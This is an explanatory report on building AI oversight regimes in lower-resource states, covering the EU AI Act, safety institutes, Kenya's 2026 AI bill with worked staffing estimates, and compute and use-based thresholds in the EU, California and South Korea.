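# AI evaluation and oversight in lower-resource states: what institutions a regime needs and how to build them

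## What an AI oversight regime asks of a state

An AI oversight regime is the set of laws, public bodies and procedures through which a state finds out what AI systems do and acts on what it learns. The best-known designs come from rich jurisdictions, chiefly the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Britain, which has run a government institute for testing advanced models since 2023. A regime on the EU pattern depends on a regulator with specialist staff, access to developers' records, testing facilities, and judges who can follow a technical dispute. Many states have little of this. A lower-resource state is one whose regulators have few specialist staff and small budgets, because the country is poor, small or both. Such a state may need oversight well before it has the means to provide it, because its banks may already score borrowers by algorithm and its police forces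 may already buy facial recognition.

### The parts of a regime

Every regime needs a threshold, the rule that decides which models, systems or firms a legal duty applies to. A threshold can depend on a property of the model or on how people use it, and the EU AI Act has both kinds. Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic calculations. The Act also lists uses, including some in employment and education, that make a system high-risk and subject to stricter duties.

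Some public body then has to apply the rule. It decides whether the rule covers a particular lender's software, opens a file and follows up on missing documents. To judge the software itself, it needs evidence from evaluation, which means testing a model or system to find out what it can do, how well it works and what harm it may cause. An audit is narrower, a structured and independent examination of one system that ends in documented findings.

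Laws often call for evaluation without defining what counts as a pass. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in statutes, guidance, strategies and pending bills. Ninety of them provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The great majority name a kind of test but give no benchmark or failing score. A regulator that inherits such a clause has to write the standard before applying it, which takes a good deal of work.

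Findings matter only if the body can act on them, such as by ordering a correction, suspending a product or imposing a fine. It also needs powers to obtain evidence. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives national regulators full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. They can also get the source code, on a reasoned request, if the assessment requires it and the documents have not been enough.

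Finally, somebody has to check the regulator. A firm that receives a fine may well seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. The prospect of review affects the regulator's work long before any hearing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer of a general-purpose model who faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and a right to see the file. Officials have to protect other firms' business secrets when they open it. These protections are sensible, and each takes staff time.

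### Frontier models and deployed systems

An AI oversight regime can focus on frontier models or on deployed systems, which need quite different evaluations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means asking what anyone could do with it, for example whether it gives real help towards a biological weapon or can break into a company network. A deployed system is an AI product used on real people, such as a credit scorer or a hospital alert tool, regardless of who built the model inside it. Its evaluation has to check how well it works where it is used, for example whether the alert tool goes off for the patients who need it in a particular hospital, with that hospital's records.

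Evaluating frontier AI is expensive, and a cheap version can mislead. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that testers underestimate an AI agent's abilities on cyber tasks when they set modest limits on how much computing it can use. A government that runs a small, low-budget test may therefore be falsely reassured.

Even with enough money, a state that hosts no frontier developer has no control over how models are trained, because they are built elsewhere by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "it cannot license or tax". It does have power over the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI products on its territory, since they have local offices and often licences they could lose.

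A developer can sell the same trained model in every market, so a competent evaluation done in London may be useful to officials in Lima. But nobody in London will test a credit scorer tuned to Peruvian borrowers. This is a strong reason for a lower-resource state to assign its few specialists to deployed systems first.

Supervising local apps still leaves a gap. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model that can generate sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can do this depends on its training data and safety tuning, and supervising a local app will not change either. The state can punish the use or try to keep the product out, but it cannot repair the model.

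### Three models that states copy

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for others and leaves the rest largely alone. As Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, each member state appoints a notifying authority, which designates the outside bodies that check whether a system meets the law's requirements before sale (conformity assessment). Each also appoints a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines once systems are on sale. Only the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's text of *Article 70* requires states to keep enough people permanently available who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks in depth. Even rich states have struggled with the timetable.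 By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Yet the part of the Act that other countries have mostly adopted is the high-risk category, which needs all those national authorities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report the criticism that the EU's model spreads without regard to whether the states that adopt it can enforce it.

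An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, usually without power to enforce anything. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the British one, now called AISI, on the grounds that developers' own safety research follows no common standard and that only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the early institutes as technical bodies with a clear mandate on advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Australia, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore, among others, have since formed similar bodies. Such an institute gives a state knowledge, but of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

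Supervision by existing sector regulators is the most common of the three models. The central bank supervises AI in banks, and the health authority supervises AI in hospitals. Close to four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted existed before they took on a role in AI. This model is quick to start because the regulator already knows the firms and can contact them immediately. The Emirati central bank's guidance on AI is advisory, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. But the regulator is limited to its existing powers. A financial supervisor can oversee only licensed firms, and those firms may have no duty to report an AI failure that involves no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction.

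### What institutional capacity consists of

Institutional capacity means the staff, money, legal powers, access to information and working courts that a public body needs to do what the law requires of it. Published checklists use different criteria. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores an oversight body on its mandate, independence, powers, funding and expertise, and gives top marks only for long-term, ring-fenced funding with a plan to recruit and keep specialists. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, also count data centres, research output and private investment. These broader measures are useful for comparing countries, but a regulator doesn't need a domestic chip supply to oversee credit scoring.

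Access should be treated separately from powers because a developer with no office or assets in the country may not reply to an official's request for test results, even when a statute entitles the official to them. Courts belong on the list because if a judge suspends an order for three years, it does little during that time.

AISI shows how the lack of one component can disable the others. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its testers recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets out. It therefore has access to models only as long as developers agree, and if one refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament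 or the public. Without access, its staff and funding are of little use, and without powers over developers, there is no order for the courts to uphold.

Britain has still benefited from the arrangement, because developers have mostly cooperated and often fix the problems the institute finds. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. A ministry in a small or poor country should not plan on the same cooperation.

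Lower-resource states are more likely to have the opposite gap, with legal powers but nobody to use them. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a case study of Nigeria, found that legal provisions on AI often go unenforced because agencies lack the skills, the resources or the will.

Small rich jurisdictions share part of this difficulty. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein writes from the Cayman Islands, a financial centre of 89,000 people with a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. She thinks building one there would be illogical. A population that small will produce few AI auditors, whatever the budget. But a wealthy territory can hire from abroad or pay a foreign laboratory, and its decision-makers can all meet in one room, which she thinks helps them act quickly. A larger, poorer country may well have capable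 graduates but be unable to pay them enough to keep them.

### An invented country

A hypothetical country of 15 million people illustrates the scale. Its data protection office has 60 staff and a budget of US$3 million a year. Four of the staff are available for AI work, each for 1,600 hours a year, or 6,400 hours in total. The country has no testing laboratory and no specialist court.

The budget is US$50,000 per employee, which must cover rent, travel and legal costs as well as salaries. AISI offers its specialists up to £145,000, or about US$195,000. At that salary, the invented country's whole data protection budget would pay for fifteen people and leave almost nothing for the computing needed to run tests.

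The office has some leverage, since local banks and hospitals already have reason to answer its letters. But its powers come from data protection law, so an AI product that does harm without misusing personal data may fall outside them until parliament passes a new law.

### Whether to legislate before the capacity exists

The argument for such a country passing an AI law now is that AI systems are already in use. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), by two former Bangladeshi civil servants, points to biased credit decisions, deepfakes in gender-based violence and facial recognition without legal authority, which Indonesia rolled out for law enforcement in 2024. AISI's position also lends some support to passing a law, because a regulator without a statute can only make requests.

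Chowdhury and Das spend most of their article on the danger of legislating badly. They argue that an unenforceable law does harm of its own, because citizens believe they have a protection that they lack and investors believe in a regulator that does not function. Bangladesh's 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments and a committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das expect the country's new data authority to open with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning. Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost US$76.5 million over five years. It had raised US$1.2 million in 2023, the policy's first year. The shortfall may have narrowed since, but the office meant to run the policy had still not opened by April 2026.

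The evidence that such laws go unenforced is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Besides the Nigerian study, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of disinformation laws around the world, concludes that formal powers alone do not indicate a capacity to enforce. It notes that apprehensions in South Korea rose in 2024 as the police set up a dedicated task force. This fits the idea that staffing matters, though one coincidence proves little. Chowdhury and Das assert that people rely on unenforced AI laws and suffer for it, but they do not measure how many do.

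They do not conclude that poor countries should wait. They want one well-funded body with real authority, training for officials before AI goes into use, government databases that can exchange data, and rules for two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. Deasey-Weinstein disagrees about the sequence and would put public education before regulation, but she too wants existing regulators equipped to handle AI. The dispute is therefore largely about how much law to pass at once. If the invented country created seven new bodies, as in Bangladesh, its four AI officials would average roughly half a person per body. They might be able to enforce a law limited to, say, lending and hospitals, depending on how many of their 6,400 hours each duty takes.

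## Estimating the work a law creates and the staff available to do it

Before parliament votes on an AI law, a ministry can estimate how much work the law will create. It should start by listing every task the draft gives the regulator. Some will appear outside the clause headed "functions", such as writing an annual report, issuing guidelines or chairing a committee.

For each task, the ministry then multiplies the number of cases it expects in a year by the hours one case takes. For continuous work, such as public education, it estimates one total for the year. It also records who could do each task, because a lawyer with free time can't replace someone able to test a model. Finally, it adds up the hours needed for each skill and compares them with the hours current staff can supply.

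The number of cases is usually the least certain figure. A draft law may cover "finance" when nobody knows how many lenders use a scoring model, though the central bank could find out by writing to its licensees. Hours per case are easier to estimate because an office can time one audit. Where an office can only guess, it can calculate the workload with a low and a high figure to see whether the guess matters.

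It also helps to mark the tasks that people outside the office start. Complaints arrive whether or not staff have time for them, but officials choose when to begin an audit, so they are likely to postpone audits first when hours run short.

### What Kenya's AI bill asks of a regulator

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, is a good draft to try this kind of estimate on. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, as iAfrica reported, the High Court had issued an order on a petition about missing safeguards for high-risk AI. The bill had its first reading on 2 April, and the Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May.

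According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with sixteen listed functions, although the public register of high-risk systems appears twice. The commissioner would assess the risks of AI systems, audit whether they comply with the law and monitor them once they are in use (market surveillance). The office would investigate complaints and run regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision. It would also have to run AI literacy programmes nationwide, through schools, ICT hubs and county governments.

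Under other clauses, the commissioner would also sort AI systems into four risk levels, review the impact assessments for public-sector systems, write guidelines on subjects from bias detection to retraining workers, and chair an advisory committee that meets at least four times a year. One clause could reduce this work by letting the commissioner delegate any power to another statutory regulator.

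The high-risk category is very wide, covering systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. A chatbot that tells farmers when to plant could therefore be subject to the same duties as software that analyses X-rays. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, keep data sets and documentation, and make the system's decisions explainable.

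Deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Lesser offences, such as failing to disclose how a system works, could bring a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. The office's money would come from the National Assembly, grants, donations, and whatever it earned through its work. The digest gives no amount for any of these sources.

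The bill leaves much of the detail to regulations that the responsible minister would write later. These would cover the criteria for each risk level, appeals, fees, and the procedures and timelines for assessments and audits. This makes the workload hard to estimate, because the number of audits depends on rules that do not exist yet.

### The bill's duties in hours

Suppose the parliament of the invented country passed the same duties and gave them to the four AI officials in its data protection office. Every figure in the table is an assumption chosen for illustration. The third column is for 300 high-risk systems in use. The last column is for a narrower law that covers only lending and hospitals, with 80 systems, and leaves sandboxes and literacy to others.

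| Duty | Who can do it | Hours a year, all seven sectors | Hours a year, lending and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the register | Case officer | 300 entries × 2 = 600 | 80 × 2 = 160 |
| Review public-sector impact assessments | Lawyer | 60 × 15 = 900 | 16 × 15 = 240 |
| Audit high-risk systems | Technical specialist | 30 × 120 = 3,600 | 8 × 120 = 960 |
| Check systems already in use | Technical specialist | 40 × 20 = 800 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
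| Investigate complaints | Case officer | 150 × 8 = 1,200 | 40 × 8 = 320 |
| Supervise sandbox trials | Technical specialist | 5 × 120 = 600 | 0 |
| Write guidelines | Lawyer | 6 × 150 = 900 | 2 × 150 = 300 |
| Run literacy programmes | Case officer | 1,600 | 0 |
| Advise ministries, report, prepare budgets | Lawyer | 800 | 800 |
| **Total** | | **11,000** | **2,980** |

The full list needs 11,000 hours, or nearly seven people, and the office has 6,400 hours. If only one of the four officials can test a model, and the other three are lawyers and case officers, the office has 1,600 hours for 5,000 hours of technical work. Hiring three more lawyers would bring the office to 11,200 hours, more than the full list needs, but two thirds of the technical work would still go undone.

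The regulations have not yet been written, and their content could change the staffing estimate far more than any error in the hours per case. The figures in the table are for an office that audits one high-risk system in ten each year. If the regulations required a yearly audit of every high-risk system, audits alone would take 36,000 hours and the office would need 27 people. If they required an audit only after a serious complaint, and five such complaints came in, the office's total work would fall to 8,000 hours and it would need five people. A parliament that votes on such a bill without seeing the audit rules doesn't know how many staff the office will need.

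The narrower law would take less than half of the available staff hours and 1,160 of the specialist's 1,600. If every task took twice as long as estimated in the table, there would still be enough staff hours in total, but the specialist would be 720 hours over. Even the narrower law therefore depends on one person, who may leave.

### Why the bill stalled

The bill's critics disagreed about its flaws. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a policy brief from Strathmore University in Nairobi, Onyango (2026) praises the overall design but finds four main problems. The maximum fine, about US$38,000, is trivial for a multinational, whereas the EU can fine up to 7% of global turnover. The commissioner's office would do all conformity assessments, which would create a backlog and a conflict of interest when a government-appointed regulator assesses government systems. The bill does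 nothing for speakers of Kenya's more than 44 languages, though speech and text systems often work worse in some languages than in others. It also sets no standard for measuring risk, so the commissioner would have no consistent way to tell whether a hospital's system complies.

Onyango compares three options. Passing the bill as drafted would be quickest, but its gaps would be hard to repair later. A full redraft would take at least 18 to 24 months to become law, and until then AI systems would keep affecting people with no binding framework. Onyango recommends seven amendments, which would take perhaps three to six months. They include fines of at least 2% of revenue, with a separate cap for small firms and public bodies. The amendments would also have auditors accredited by Kenya's national accreditation service examine high-risk systems, extend the law to foreign systems that affect people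 in Kenya, and require systems to perform fairly in Kiswahili, English and county languages. The commissioner would have twelve months to publish a framework for measuring risk.

These amendments would improve the law on paper, but most of them would add to the regulator's work. Covering foreign systems means more cases, and testing in several languages makes each case take longer. Writing the risk framework would be a large task for a new office in its first year. Only the use of outside auditors would reduce the office's work, and staff would still have to read the auditors' findings and decide how to respond.

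The Senate committee had nearly the opposite complaint about penalties. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported in October that the committee had rejected the bill because the fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi thinks this worry is fair. Kenyan AI firms are mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins and no compliance departments. Ngugi also describes fines linked to turnover, but the Senate's digest lists only fixed maximums, and the lack of turnover-linked fines is one of Onyango's main criticisms.

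Both sides can be right about the fine, because US$38,000 could close a start-up but would go unnoticed at a global technology company. Flat maximum fines usually have this problem. Onyango's percentage fine with a cap for small firms would answer much of this objection, but it would do less about the paperwork. The bill would require a start-up to keep data sets, and a start-up that adapts somebody else's model may not have the data used to train it.

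The committee also argued that a national policy should come before AI legislation. It recommended for this reason that the Senate not proceed with the bill, according to a 4 December report, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). In March, the Senate had already debated a motion asking the technology ministry to develop such a policy (Mzalendo, *Senate Hansard*, 2026). The full Senate decides whether to drop the bill, but Kenya is now close to the long delay that Onyango warned about. In the meantime, the Data Protection Act of 2019 partly covers automated decisions.

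A policy would be worth waiting for if it settled how many systems the law should cover and who would audit them. If it only lists principles, the next bill will also leave those questions unanswered.

### What Kenya's data protection office shows about supply

The AI commissioner's office would have started with no staff. The best guide to what Kenya could have built is its Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which faced the same problem when it opened in November 2020. In 2021 The Standard reported that that office had 10 employees for 92 approved posts, 57 of which were technical.

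The office has grown a good deal since then. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which contains the office's accounts for the year to June 2025, notes that two employees made up about 2% of the workforce. This implies a staff of roughly 100. The office filled twelve more posts that year and revised its list of approved positions, so the 2021 figure of 92 no longer measures its vacancies. It also named staff retention as a major risk, because private firms compete for people who know data protection.

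It had a budget of 860 million shillings, or about US$6.5 million at Onyango's exchange rate. Registration fees supplied 50 million of this and the Treasury nearly all the rest, sometimes late. Only a quarter of its running costs went on employees. Advertising, printing and awareness campaigns cost 149 million shillings, while investigations, enforcement, compliance and inspection together cost 89 million. This suggests that the AI bill's literacy programmes could be a major expense.

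More money may be hard to find. Kenya News Agency (2025) put the cost of the office's 2025–2029 plan at 12.64 billion shillings, or about 2.5 billion a year, which is nearly three times the office's recent annual budget. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said that resources were getting tighter.

Qualified leaders are scarce too. Kassait's single six-year term ends in late 2026, and according to allAfrica the Public Service Commission wants a successor with a master's degree and ten years of relevant experience. The AI bill set similar requirements for its own commissioner, plus ten years in management, so both offices would have been recruiting from the same small group of candidates.

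The office's best-known figure is its resolution rate, which was 96% in the year to June 2025, when it reported resolving 1,988 of the 2,071 complaints it received. *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) gives the same rate for the period since 2020, with 6,516 of 6,817 complaints resolved. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the total received had reached 9,061 by January 2026. If both totals follow the same counting rules, the office received more complaints between those two reports than in the whole of the previous financial year.

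This is an achievement for an office that had ten people in 2021. It shows that the public knows where to complain and that the staff can log a case, contact the organisation and close the file without a large backlog, all of which an AI regulator needs.

The rate is a much weaker guide to how the cases ended. The office issued 101 formal determinations in the year, about one for every twenty complaints it resolved. Since the Act came into force, it has made 184 compensation orders and settled 84 cases through alternative dispute resolution, which together come to 3% of the complaints received. Many of the rest may have been baseless, or simple enough to resolve with a letter. Enforcement is harder to judge because the office's figures conflict. Its annual report gives 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in one passage, but 16 and 20 in a table.

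The office's record on audits is better evidence for estimating technical audits than its record on complaints. Against a target of 50 audits and inspections of organisations that handle personal data, it completed 46, with 31 in the public sector and 15 in the private sector. It also started 13 investigations on its own initiative. At the same pace of audits and inspections, an AI office would need almost 22 years to cover an assumed 1,000 high-risk systems once.

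The office attributed the shortfall to some private organisations being unable to afford the accredited auditors who carry out these audits. Onyango wants AI audits to work in much the same way, and they would probably cost more. Accreditation can shift work from a regulator to outside auditors, but the audits happen only if somebody pays for them.

Data protection audits also require different skills from audits of AI systems. A data protection auditor checks whether an organisation had a lawful reason to collect data, kept it secure and recorded what it did. An auditor of a credit scorer has to obtain its past decisions, compare them with who repaid, and check whether it wrongly rejects some groups more often than others. Four of the office's senior managers hold a professional certificate in auditing information systems. That training is useful for examining access controls and records,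 but it doesn't show that they could test a model statistically. The quickest way for Kenya to find out would be to have the office try to audit one deployed credit scorer.

### Why a country score cannot replace the count

Governments often use an international assessment to judge whether they are ready to regulate AI. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, used to produce a national report with recommendations rather than a rank. The AGILE Index, developed by researchers in China, gives countries scores. Its 2025 edition compared 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped under AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and the effectiveness of those instruments.

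The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, in 2024, covered 138 countries and 19 subjects, such as bias and children's rights. It gave credit for government frameworks, government actions and the work of universities, companies and civil society. The index now has a 2026 edition.

Assessments of this kind are useful for spotting a missing law or persuading a finance minister that neighbouring countries are ahead. UNESCO's questionnaire may also reveal facts that belong in a workload estimate, such as which ministries already use AI. But a score isn't measured in hours, so it can't be compared with the 6,400-hour figure. It also describes a country, while the workload depends on a particular draft of the law. If Kenya's senators had cut the bill's seven high-risk sectors to two, the commissioner's work would have shrunk by more than half without changing the number of data scientists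 in Nairobi.

A strong score for university research doesn't mean that the regulator employs anyone who can test a model. A country's score on an index that rewards frameworks can also rise while its shortage of regulatory staff gets worse. If Kenya had passed the bill as drafted, its score for having a binding law would probably have risen at once, while its new commissioner would have taken on sixteen functions with no staff.

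## Deciding which models and systems the law covers

A regulator's caseload depends mostly on the threshold the law sets. The law can base that threshold on the computing used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, the area in which people use a system, or the number of people it affects. It can also let an authority designate models and systems individually. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only two of them, the EU and South Korea, use a numerical trigger or designation.

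| Threshold | What the regulator must observe | Who has the information | How to check it from abroad | When to update it | What mistakes cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total operations used in training | The developer | Estimate it from published model and data sizes | About once a year | Too low, and files pile up on ordinary models. Too high, and a dangerous smaller model escapes. |
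| Tested capability | Results on agreed tests | The developer and a few institutes | Get access to the model, or read published results | Whenever models outgrow the tests | A false alarm burdens a safe model. A weak test clears a dangerous one. |
| Area of use | What a system decides, and where | The bank, hospital or ministry using it | Seldom necessary, because the user is local | Every few years | Too wide, and trivial tools fill the queue. Too narrow, and some victims have no regulator. |
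| People affected | Users, or people the system makes decisions about | The local user, or a foreign provider for online products | Compare the provider's figure with traffic estimates | Seldom | Popular, harmless products come in. Small, dangerous ones stay out. |
| Designation | Enough evidence to justify each decision | Whoever will answer the authority's letters | Read another authority's decision | Case by case | A wrong decision can end in court. A late one leaves a product unsupervised. |

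### Calculating training compute

Engineers often approximate the compute used to train a language model as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. To reach 10^26, the threshold in California and South Korea, the larger model would need about 42 trillion tokens.

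Anyone can do this calculation if the developer publishes both numbers. The formula leaves out some later work, such as reinforcement learning. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. Many developers publish neither number, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies may not track the exact figure. Outsiders can still make rough estimates, and Schwab and colleagues used such estimates to place France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below 10^26.

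Regulators in richer states also take the figure largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines rely on what developers report, with no independent technical check that the figure is right or that the developer disclosed every training run. But the European Commission can now follow up a suspicious figure. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

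### The EU, Californian and Korean lines

A model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations still counts as a systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. That panel is still new, having first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission must amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary, and can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

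The European Commission says it wanted to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, and it estimated that training one would cost tens of millions of euros.

California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, using criteria that include whether people outside a company can verify whether the law covers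 it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The frontier safety duties apply only to models that meet three conditions, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*: they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, they represent the state of the art, and they are capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the compute threshold, although the government expected some to meet it soon.

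Countries copying these rules should check the unit. Eichen and an opinion article, IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, both give the Korean threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft decree counted total operations. The former US executive order on AI did use speed to define large computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations per second would cover nobody, because it would require a cluster a million times faster than the US threshold.

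A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, which is enough to cover the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds burden few firms, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This holds if the threshold rises with the frontier, but with a fixed threshold, a small office will receive more files each year on models that are no longer exceptional.

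### Whether compute still tracks capability

The main recent objection concerns inference, the computing a model uses when it answers a question. A system can give better answers by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in one that makes heavy use of inference. These figures are illustrative, but no existing regime that the paper examines attaches a duty to inference compute.

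*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, a measure it describes as imperfect. This would be awkward to apply because the amount of inference can change with every customer and every question, so a developer could not know before release whether its model was above or below the threshold. A regulator would need usage records from everyone running the model.

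*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the training-compute threshold because it is objective and lets governments act early. It also argues that capability tests cannot detect dangers nobody thought to test for, though they can help set the threshold. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a useful first screen. The disagreement is mostly about how much to add to that screen.

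A lower-resource state would struggle to use tested capability as its own threshold, because it would need access to the models, a set of tests and people to rerun them as models improve. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, Stan reports, while the invented country has four officials for all its AI work. An easier option is to require anyone selling a frontier model locally to file the transparency report that California already makes the developer publish. The report lists the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. An official could read it in an hour and see, for example, that a model on sale to local clinics doesn't officially support the language their patients speak.

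### Lists of uses

The other part of the Korean law depends heavily on the wording of a list. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of "high-impact" AI, including drinking water, medical devices, loan and job assessments, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and the grading of schoolchildren. The government can add areas by decree, but the IAPP article criticises the ministry for choosing not to.

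Several entries name a particular decision, such as assessing a loan, whereas Kenya's draft covers finance as a whole. A small office can apply a list of decisions more easily. A bank knows whether software helps it decide who gets a loan, but may use hundreds of programs related to finance.

The ministry's guidelines narrow the Korean list further. An operator first checks whether its system is used in a listed area, then whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen explains that, for many sectors, a system is generally not covered if a person with proper authority thoroughly reviews its output and makes the final decision. The system is more likely to be covered if that person merely signs off.

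This can mean that a long list covers nothing in practice. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported the government's view that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, though highly autonomous vehicles might in future. The boundary remains hard to apply. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, complained in Seoul on 16 November that the law does not make clear who owes which duties.

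Exempting systems whose decisions are reviewed by a person saves a regulator work only if it takes firms' word that the review happens. A lender can put a clerk's name on every automated refusal, and the regulator would have to check how often the clerk overrules the software and how long each file takes to know whether the clerk makes the decision. A lower-resource state that wants this exemption could require firms to record both figures and withdraw the exemption from any firm that can't produce them.

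Korean operators can also ask the ministry to confirm whether their system is covered, although the answer doesn't bind a court. This service is helpful, but it also adds to the regulator's caseload. If a hundred firms in the invented country asked and each answer took five hours, the office would spend 500 hours on these requests before reviewing anything.

### Narrowing the invented country's list

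Suppose the invented country's law covers the 300 high-risk systems from the earlier estimate, but requires the office to review every one each year. At 80 hours per review, less than the 120 assumed for a full audit, the reviews would take 24,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for 15 staff. The four available officials have 6,400 hours a year, enough for 80 reviews if they do nothing else, so they would need almost four years to review every system once.

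The table shows what happens if parliament keeps the list but limits which systems need a review. The numbers of systems are assumed, and a real ministry would replace them with figures from a survey of banks, hospitals and public bodies.

| Systems that need a yearly review | Systems | Hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every high-risk system | 300 | 24,000 | 15 |
| Those making decisions about more than 50,000 people a year | 90 | 7,200 | 4.5 |
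| Those used by public bodies | 60 | 4,800 | 3 |
| Those that could cause death, serious injury, detention or loss of livelihood | 75 | 6,000 | 3.75 |
| Those that could cause such harm and either affect more than 50,000 people or belong to a public body | 30 | 2,400 | 1.5 |

A limit based only on the number of people still leaves too much work. It would also exempt an alert tool in a private clinic with 8,000 patients, even though a missed alert could kill someone. A limit based on public-sector use is the easiest to apply, since a ministry can list its own software. There is also a good case for it because people can't choose a different police force, but it would exempt every private lender.

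Severity of harm is the criterion closest to the law's purpose, but it requires the most judgement to apply. A firm will say that its product could not take away anyone's livelihood. The office can avoid many of these arguments if the law lists outcomes, such as refusal of a disability benefit, instead of covering any "significant" harm.

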